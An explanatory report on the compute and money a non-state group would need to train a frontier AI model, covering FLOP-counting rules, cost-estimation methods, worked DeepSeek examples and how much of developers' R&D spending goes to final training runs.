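# How much compute and money a non-state group would need to build a frontier AI system

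## What the question asks

A frontier AI system is a model that matches the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date. In December 2026 a handful of companies make such systems, and the largest of them spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. Whether anyone else could do the same matters for AI governance, because a government can keep track of a few very large organisations more easily than every start-up or criminal group that might build one. People in this debate usually cite estimates of training cost, which are easy to misread because people use "cost", "frontier" and "non-state group" in several senses.

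### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers in two stages.

In pre-training, the developer collects a vast amount of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Software measures the error in the predictions and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that European law requires, OpenAI chose the form's highest option for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions.

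Post-training turns the pre-trained model into something people can use. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers and then, increasingly, applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code, or another model. Pre-training and post-training together make up the final training run, which produces the model the developer releases.

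Both stages consist of arithmetic, and "compute" means the amount of it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single arithmetic step. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risks" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second, so a single H100 would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 operations. Developers therefore run thousands of chips at the same time.

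With more compute, developers can train a model with more parameters on more text, and as both grow, the model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Developers can fit that curve to small runs and forecast the result of a large one before paying for it. Abilities such as writing software or finding a flaw in a proof are distinct from prediction error, but they have tended to improve as it falls. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because it correlates with scores on benchmarks (standard tests for models).

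The proxy is loose. Training compute grew roughly a hundredfold with each early version of OpenAI's GPT series, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern, but it fell far short. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that OpenAI used less compute on GPT-5's final run than on GPT-4.5's, because it focused on post-training and was in a hurry to release the model. Epoch also says that GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's. So a better model can come from a smaller final run, even if its development takes more compute overall.

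### Two costs that move in opposite directions

"What does it cost to build a frontier system?" can mean two things. Frontier cost is the price of matching the best systems of the day, so it changes whenever those systems do. Fixed-capability cost is the price, at a given date, of training a model to a level that others have already reached. Frontier cost has risen over the years, while fixed-capability cost has fallen. A lot of disagreement about small groups comes from people quoting one cost when the question is about the other.

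In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy; by 2021 it cost $5. Heim and Pilz report these figures in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* and attribute the fall to two trends. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, a factor of 4 over the period. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together, these trends make the task about 160 times cheaper, close to the observed 200. Image classifiers are much smaller than language models, so the cost of training a language model may not fall at the same rate.

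Heim and Pilz describe two effects of such gains. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance each year, which also helps the big spenders.

Suppose, for illustration, that a leader spends $1 billion and a follower spends $10 million, and that both become four times as efficient each year. The follower needs a hundredfold gain to reach the leader's present level, which takes about 3.3 years. By then the leader's $1 billion also goes a hundred times as far, so the follower is still about 3.3 years behind.

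Heim and Pilz state that this result assumes everyone gets the same efficiency gains and nobody's budget changes. In practice, the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. But if leaders publish their trained models, followers don't have to pay to train their own.

For a more recent case, take step-by-step reasoning. In December 2024 OpenAI released the full version of o1, the first widely used model to write out long intermediate work on a hard mathematics or science problem before answering. That was the frontier, and users paid for access to it. Today the same kind of ability is free. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, a model with 31 billion parameters that dates from April 2026, is available to anyone under a permissive licence, and NVIDIA's *gemma-4-31b-it* describes it as designed for reasoning and coding on consumer graphics cards and workstations.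 (Google paid for the training, so the example shows how ordinary the capability has become, not what a small group would have had to spend to produce it.)

### Who counts as a non-state group

Taken literally, "non-state group" means any organisation that is not part of a government and lacks a government's resources. OpenAI and Anthropic are not part of any government. OpenAI started as a non-profit, as its president Greg Brockman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

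It is less clear whether they lack a government's resources. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic just under $10 billion between July and September 2026. At that rate, the yearly cost would be almost $40 billion, more than the entire budget of many national governments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. So in the literal sense, several non-state groups have already built frontier systems. People who ask whether one could do so usually have a smaller group in mind, and the answer depends on how much smaller.

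A series of budgets, each ten times the previous one, makes the size explicit. Each budget represents everything a group could put into a single project.

| Budget | Kinds of group that might command it |
|---|---|
| About $1 million | A university laboratory, a volunteer collective, a small criminal ring |
| About $10 million | A young start-up, a non-profit research institute, an established ransomware gang |
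| About $100 million | A well-funded start-up, a very rich individual, a large criminal organisation |
| About $1 billion | A leading AI start-up below the top few, a big listed company, an armed group that holds territory and taxes it |
| About $10 billion | OpenAI, Anthropic and the largest technology companies |

These placements are rough, and groups of the same kind differ enormously in wealth. A group with enough money may still be unable to turn it into chips, staff and a working model. Even the groups placed highest are limited in what they can afford. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

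### Building a system and getting hold of one

The cheapest way for a group to get a capable model is to download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published, rather than train its own. Developers had downloaded Google's Gemma models more than 400 million times by the time Google introduced the fourth generation, according to Google's *Gemma 4*. People who download a model do not have to pay for its training, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

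Customers rent access to the strongest public models by sending requests to the developer's computers and paying by the token. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current top model for general use, as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, $1 million, the smallest budget considered here, buys 25 billion output tokens. The customer does not get the weights, and the developer decides what the service may do. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The company's documentation for Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), says it has also made the model less effective at requests aimed at frontier model development, such as help with pre-training pipelines.

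Copying a model means either stealing its weights or distilling it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers part of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the original expense.

In the strict sense, a group builds a system independently if it assembles its own data and does its own pre-training and post-training. Many developers instead start from someone else's open weights and do only the post-training. Epoch AI does not treat the result as a new model when it counts models above a compute threshold. For example, it counts V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one model because R1 is V3 with further post-training. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of any earlier model, yet it trained Astra partly on synthetic data, which is material generated by AI systems. Some of that data came from its own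 GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some from specialised models, including third-party ones. Complete independence from earlier models may no longer exist, even among leading developers. A group therefore counts as a builder if it pays for and runs the pre-training.

### The frontier in December 2026

The leading public models come from three families. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and a sister version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). The two names mark different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding release describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model, with extra restrictions on Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's best public model is GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to September's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 family reached the general public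 in October, when Google announced its first member (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

Their ranking depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, but found it poor at software engineering. Rankings also change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon 53 points on the firm's index of model intelligence, against 30 for the large model Google released in February.

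The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic at first gave only a handful of organisations access to its Mythos class because it considered existing safeguards too weak, then released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A group that matched Fable 5.2 would therefore have caught up with the best public models but still be behind the laboratories' unreleased ones.

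OpenAI has come closest to disclosing how much compute it used for training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI described the model as the product of its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip most developers train on) at a site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) adds that 400,000 more are planned. Total compute also depends on how long the chips ran, which OpenAI has not said. Its European disclosure is detailed about data but contains no compute figure. Google called Gemini 4 its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026), but gave no number. No FLOP total from Anthropic for Fable 5.2 is publicly known.

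Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of current frontier models themselves, because developers generally do not disclose it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI developers disclose, found that training compute is among the subjects on which companies reveal least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview of its findings is Grok 4's, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released that model in July 2025.

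## How the cost of a training run is estimated

Outsiders estimate the cost of a training run by working out how many arithmetic operations it took, and then what it would cost to rent enough chips for long enough to perform them. The calculation is simple, but the inputs are harder to get.

### Counting the operations

For a large language model, the usual rule is:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

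The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies the numbers that represent the token by its parameters and adds up the results, which takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per parameter. The software then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust it. This takes about 4 FLOP per parameter, because at every layer the software calculates both how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs.

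The rule uses active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in 2026, has 384 experts in each layer and sends each token through six of them, plus one that processes every token. It has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, but only 49 billion are used to process any one token. Using the total in the rule would overstate the compute 33-fold.

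*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives more exact counts for four models, and the rule's estimates for these range from 19% too low to 10% too high. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, the paper gives 250 billion FLOP per token, while the rule gives 222 billion. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones, and this probably explains most of the gap.

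An outsider can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the speed the chips achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests comparing the two results to verify what a developer declares. The European Commission's guidelines for the AI Act (2025) include an annex on estimating training compute. Developers may use either approach if the result is accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

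### Turning operations into dollars

The second step uses this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the FLOP by that number gives chip-hours, and multiplying those by the rental price gives the cost in dollars. The formula gives the same cost for 1,000 chips running for six weeks as for 10,000 chips running for four days, because both use about a million chip-hours.

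**Peak speed** is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can perform in a second. It depends on the number format, because a chip works faster on shorter, less precise numbers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for the Nvidia H800 with 16-bit numbers. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower links to other chips.

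**Utilisation** is the share of that peak that a run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Zhao and colleagues report one measurement in which a training step for DeepSeek-V3 took 19.9 seconds, and chips sat idle for about 2.1 of those seconds because the next piece of work had not reached them.

Utilisation can be calculated from the same measurements. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At 250 billion FLOP per token, each chip performed about 3.85 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 39% of its 16-bit peak. Another convention, which also counts attention operations that the result doesn't need, gives 44%. Few developers publish such measurements, so outsiders usually assume a range. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training on H800s, which is lower than their usual figure because the chip has slower memory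 and links.

**Price per chip-hour** comes from the rental market, where it varies by date and contract type. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts one-year contracts for an H100 at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Most rentals run for six months or longer at privately negotiated rates, so advertised prices can be misleading. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

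### A worked example: DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek discloses more than most developers, which makes its models good test cases. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model, the company confirms both inputs to the first formula: 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. So

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

This estimate is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a gap smaller than the rule's error. If the rule underestimated the total by the same proportion as it does for DeepSeek-V3, the exact count would be 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

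The inputs to the second formula are assumptions, because DeepSeek does not give the type of chip, the chip-hours or the cost. It tested part of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, so even the manufacturer is uncertain. If it used H800s at 25% utilisation and paid $2 per chip-hour, each chip would perform about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour, and the run would take 10.9 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million. On 10,000 chips it would last about 45 days.

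| Assumptions | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35% utilisation, $1.50 an hour | 7.8 million | $12 million |
| 25% utilisation, $2 an hour | 10.9 million | $22 million |
| 15% utilisation, $3 an hour | 18.2 million | $55 million |

The ranges for utilisation and price come from Denain and Wu, who treat the ends of each range as 10th and 90th percentiles. A run that combined the lowest utilisation with the highest price would therefore be unusual. If the two vary independently, there is about an 80% chance that the cost lies between $15 million and $44 million.

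The $2 price is reasonable for the time. DeepSeek tested the finished model on a mathematics contest from February 2026, so pre-training probably happened in late 2025 or early 2026, between SemiAnalysis's two data points. At the October 2026 transaction price, the same 10.9 million chip-hours would cost $30 million.

### What the number format changes

The calculation above uses the H800's speed with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, in a format called FP8, and mentions an existing FP8 training framework in its V4 report. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak FP8 speed at 1.513 × 10^15 operations a second, about 1.5 times the 16-bit figure. At that speed and the same 25% utilisation, the estimated cost of V4-Pro's pre-training falls from $22 million to $14 million.

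Zhao and colleagues calculated V3's 39% utilisation against the 16-bit peak, so it already includes whatever speed DeepSeek gained from FP8. Combining it with the faster 8-bit peak would count that gain twice. Measured against the 8-bit peak, the same run achieved 25%. Each percentage, multiplied by its own peak, gives the same number of operations per second, and the same $14 million for V4-Pro if it trained as efficiently as V3. For DeepSeek, $14 million is therefore a better guess than $22 million, but a less experienced group should not expect to match its engineers.

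DeepSeek also used a 4-bit format, FP4, for some of the model's parameters in post-training. This saved memory and made text generation more efficient, but it did not speed up the training arithmetic, because the software converted the 4-bit numbers back to 8-bit ones before calculating with them.

### Why post-training is harder to cost

All these figures cover only pre-training. DeepSeek describes its post-training method but not how much compute it used. The company first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and acting as an agent, each on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. It then distilled more than ten of these specialists into a single model, which generated its own answers and was trained to bring its predictions closer to those of the relevant specialist.

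The 6 × rule does not fit reinforcement learning well, because the model has to generate the tokens it learns from, whereas in pre-training they already exist. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes the usual 6. A discarded token therefore takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and one that the model learns from takes about 8. In DeepSeek's distillation step, a specialist model also has to process each token, which brings the count to about 10 if the specialist is as large as the student. Using another model to grade the answers adds more. To estimate the total, an outsider would need to know how many tokens fall into each group, which developers rarely publish.

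Utilisation is also lower and less certain in reinforcement learning. A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Some answers are much longer than others, so many chips are nearly idle towards the end of a batch. Outsiders know little about the actual figure; Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in the body of their article but 1–10% in the appendix.

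Suppose V4-Pro's post-training took a tenth as many operations as its pre-training. On H800s at $2 an hour, with utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak, post-training would cost $2.7 million at 20% utilisation, $11 million at 5% and $55 million at 1%. It could therefore cost from an eighth to two and a half times as much as pre-training.

A cost formula based on AI chip-hours leaves out the other computers needed to run a model's attempts as it learns to write software or use tools. DeepSeek runs these attempts in isolated test environments, and a single cluster manages hundreds of thousands of these environments at once.

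It is also unclear which models to count. DeepSeek's specialist models were intermediate products, but the final model learned from them. For the EU's compute threshold, Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions.

### Three ways to put a price on a run

The V4-Pro calculation prices the run as if DeepSeek had rented every chip. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with two others. It is the most detailed public account of how to make such estimates, though it is best known for finding that the cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year.

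The method they prefer for frontier developers is **amortised hardware and energy**, which charges the run for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, plus electricity. Take Nvidia's A100, which cost about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server raises that by a factor of 1.66, and the network between servers by another 1.23, to about $31,000 per chip. Cottier and colleagues assume that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips do more for the same money. They then use

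amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss at the start. For a new A100 this gives about $1.10 an hour, and for one that is 18 months old about $0.70. To estimate the electricity bill, they multiply the hardware's rated power by the share it draws in practice (75% for GPUs), by an overhead of 10–25% for cooling and power distribution, and by the industrial electricity price. Across the frontier models they studied, energy came to 9% of the total on average, and the AI chips themselves to 44%.

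The second method multiplies chip-hours by the **cloud rental price**, as in the example. On average, its results are about twice as high as the first method's. The rental price covers the provider's buildings, staff and profit, and the largest developers usually own their chips or have private deals. If that ratio held for DeepSeek and the company owned its chips, the $22 million estimate would fall to about $11 million.

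Cottier and colleagues checked both methods against the two models for which they had independent cost figures:

| Model | Cost based on developers' figures | Amortised estimate | Cloud estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | About $1.2 million | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |

BLOOM came from an international research collaboration, and its cost figure is a share of the project's grant, allocated by energy use. OPT-175B came from Meta, whose engineers recorded a price of $2,500 an hour in their logbook. The amortised estimate was too low for both models, though two is a small sample. The cloud method is usually the better guide for a small group, because it is more likely to rent at market prices than to own a cluster it can keep using afterwards.

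The third method estimates the **full development cost**. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor for experiments, failed attempts and evaluation, with a median of 2.2 and a range of 1.2 to 4. They then added the pay of research and engineering staff. This took much more work, so they did it for only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. In their original summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), they gave these shares:

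| Part of the development cost | Share |
|---|---|
| Hardware (chips, servers and network) | 47–67% |
| Research and engineering staff, including equity | 29–49% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

A revised version of the paper lowers the top of the hardware range to 64%. None of the three methods includes the cost of acquiring data.

The staff share is the least certain of these, and the least likely to hold for a small group. Cottier and colleagues started from the list of contributors to each model, assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their working time on it, and multiplied by a median yearly compensation of $330,000. Much of that compensation is equity, and excluding it lowers the staff share to 19–33%. A volunteer collective might pay almost nothing for labour, while a group that has to hire experienced engineers away from a leading laboratory could pay more than the laboratory does.

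### When the developer discloses nothing

Outsiders don't know the number of active parameters or training tokens for most frontier models. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use. Estimates for other companies' models have to be based on the hardware or on indirect clues.

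OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't narrow down the total compute much from the hardware without knowing how long the run lasted. If each GPU had the peak speed of an H100 and ran at 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations a day, enough to complete V4-Pro's entire pre-training in a little over three days. At that rate, a 30-day run would total 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a 120-day run 3.6 × 10^26. Newer chips would raise both totals.

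The price of the hardware used to train Google's models is also a guess, because Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them. For one generation, the TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues estimated the manufacturing cost at about $2,200 and the price of an equally fast GPU at about $12,100. They used a figure in between, about $5,200.

Sometimes the only evidence of what a training run cost is information about the company's business. Denain and Wu estimated that the Chinese company MiniMax spent $18 million on compute to train its video model Hailuo 02, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They considered this plausible partly because the Hailuo products brought in about a third of the company's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business.

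The largest source of error depends on what the developer has disclosed. For V4-Pro's pre-training, the compute is known to within perhaps 20%, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from utilisation and price. Utilisation could change the cost by a factor of 2.3 across its range, and price could change it by a factor of 2. If post-training is included, its unknown compute and utilisation could add more uncertainty than both.

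For the wider set of models that Cottier and colleagues studied, the largest source of error was usually the number of chip-hours, which they consider accurate only to within a factor of three. Estimates of GPU prices were accurate to within a factor of two, and those of TPU prices to within a factor of four. Other assumptions mattered much less. Reasonable changes to the depreciation rate, for example, moved the average cost by 10–15%. The 90% range they give for the amortised cost of a GPU-trained model is 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for an estimate of $40 million.

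## What the price of one run leaves out

The cost formula covers only a run whose settings the developer already knows. To find those settings, the developer first trains many smaller models. Some compare designs or data mixtures. Others are ablations, which remove or change one component to see how much it matters. Developers also generate synthetic data, and sometimes they train a large model that fails or that they decide not to release. Development cost is everything a developer spends to arrive at a model: this exploratory work, the final run, the data and the staff. It can be many times the cost of the final run, which is often cheap because of the earlier work.

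### What the DeepSeek and Kimi figures cover

The most quoted low figure is $5.6 million, for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which it priced at $2 each. The number of hours is believable. A calculation from general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives about 2.5 million. At the training speed that DeepSeek's engineers later published, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2,048 chips 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours. That leaves only about 4% of the reported total for everything after pre-training.

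DeepSeek said that its $5.6 million figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. So the public misread the figure, and DeepSeek did not misstate it. Because the figure is based on a price per chip-hour, it also leaves out salaries and data work. *Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's report credits the people who annotated its data. Their pay is not in the $5.6 million.

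*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an outside analysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and financed it. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, or about 4% of that number. The analysis put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

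But $1.6 billion overstates the cost of V3, because it is the price of equipment that the two firms also used for trading, serving users and other research, and still had after the run. It makes more sense to compare the run's chip time with the chip time the firms had available. Patel and colleagues counted about 20,000 H800s and H100s among the 50,000 chips. A year's use of those 20,000 is worth about $350 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the V3 run accounts for 1.6% of that. Outsiders don't know how much of the rest went into developing V3.

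Staff alone probably cost more than the run. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek employs about 150 people, and they mention alleged pay offers of more than $1.3 million for promising candidates. Even at an average salary of $100,000, 150 people would cost $15 million a year, nearly three times the price of the run.

The $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, has much weaker support. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot launches open-source ‘Kimi K2 Thinking’ AI with a trillion parameters* (2025) attributes it to an anonymous source who spoke to CNBC. Within days, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this "is not an official number" and that the cost is hard to quantify because much of it is research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi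 K2*).

It isn't even clear which training the $4.6 million paid for. K2 Thinking is a variant of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 (The Star, *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate*, 2025), so the sum might cover the whole model or only the extra training that turned K2 into a reasoning model. Nobody has published chip-hours for it. Even so, a United Nations University page presents the figure under a heading that describes the "compute moat", the protection that high computing costs give the leaders, as "evaporating".

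Other models have similarly low published training costs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists $0.53 million for MiniMax's language model M1. That sum covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s. MiniMax had first continued pre-training one of its existing models on 7.5 trillion tokens. With 46 billion active parameters, this takes about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $4.7 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. The continued pre-training, which has no published price, therefore probably cost about nine times as much as the reinforcement learning.

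The same guide gives 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, less than V3 cost. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development (R&D) that year, according to audited accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. A model's final run can therefore cost a few million dollars even when its developer has one of the largest research budgets in the world.

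### The share that final runs take

Calculating the rest of the spending requires both a developer's total R&D compute bill and the cost of its final runs. Developers rarely publish the total, but two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used those documents and an earlier estimate for OpenAI to work out what share of the total went to final runs.

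A company pays to develop a model before releasing it, so the study compared each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, this meant comparing spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025. The study estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOP. If a company released both a base model and a refined version of it, the study counted the base model only once.

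Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion as that year's share of a research compute cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it put research compute at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
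|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

The shares are central estimates with wide margins, and the dollar amounts for final runs are calculated from them. To get the margins for the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values for utilisation, price and any unknown FLOP counts. Each repetition used one price for all models and one utilisation for all runs of the same kind. If they had drawn these values separately for each model, the errors would have partly cancelled out and made the result look more certain than it is.

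OpenAI's share depends mostly on the cost of GPT-4.5's final run. Epoch AI assumed that this run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, which is most of the $480 million. The run would have cost $130 million with all three inputs at the low end and $1.2 billion with all three at the high end. The two-year assumption matters less. The share would be 12% if the research bill was $1 billion instead of $2 billion, and 8% if it was $3 billion.

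MiniMax's share also depends on a single model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose cost is known only to within a factor of ten. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu treat 12.2% as a lower bound because they could not remove the research behind Hailuo from the total.

The totals are also uncertain. Z.ai's total covers only computing it bought from others, so including its own hardware would lower its share. A separate Epoch AI breakdown puts MiniMax's spending on R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, as much as Denain and Wu count for twelve months. If the breakdown is right, MiniMax's share was lower than 22.6%.

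The 12.3% share for final runs could instead be too low, because spending grew quickly and the result is sensitive to the assumed delay between spending and release. The same breakdown puts Z.ai's R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, 85% of the total that Denain and Wu count for the year to June. If Z.ai's models drew mainly on compute from earlier months, when the company spent less, final runs took a larger share of the relevant spending.

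These are shares of money, and shares of FLOP would be different. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs, jobs fail and engineers stop to look for errors. Suppose final runs take 10% of the money at 30% utilisation, and everything else takes 90% at 15% utilisation. Final runs then perform about 18% of the FLOP. Multiplying their FLOP by ten would therefore overstate the total FLOP, even if multiplying their price by ten gives the right total cost.

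### From a run to a programme

Dividing one by each share gives a multiplier, which is the number of dollars a company spent on R&D compute for each dollar it spent on the final run. For a run that costs $20 million, roughly the central estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, the three companies' multipliers imply the following totals.

| Company | Multiplier | R&D compute for a $20 million final run |
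|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 4.4 | $88 million |
| Z.ai | 8.1 | $163 million |
| OpenAI | 10.4 | $208 million |

Applying the same multipliers to DeepSeek-V3 gives an R&D compute cost of $25 million to $58 million. This is a rough guess, since DeepSeek may have been either more or less economical than these three companies, but it is probably more accurate than either $5.6 million or $1.6 billion.

The multipliers may be too high for a group that wants only one model, because a company's R&D compute is also used for research towards later models and for products it abandons. Cottier and colleagues' median factor of 2.2, which is meant to cover a single model, would raise the computing cost from $20 million for the run alone to $44 million. But all three companies in the table had trained large models before, and a first-time group should expect more failed runs.

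### Whether a follower can skip the experiments

A small group doesn't have to repeat everything that OpenAI tried. Denain and Wu list several ways a follower can learn from the leaders. It can read their papers, hear rumours, study how their models behave, or train on those models' outputs. It can also learn that something is possible and concentrate on that. If this saves a lot of experimentation, final runs should take up a larger share of R&D compute for followers than for leaders.

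MiniMax fits this prediction, with 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%. It also appears to have learned directly from a leader's model, since Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai was a follower too, and its 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. MiniMax's higher share also largely disappears when Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu conclude that estimates for three companies, with such wide margins of error, can't settle the matter.

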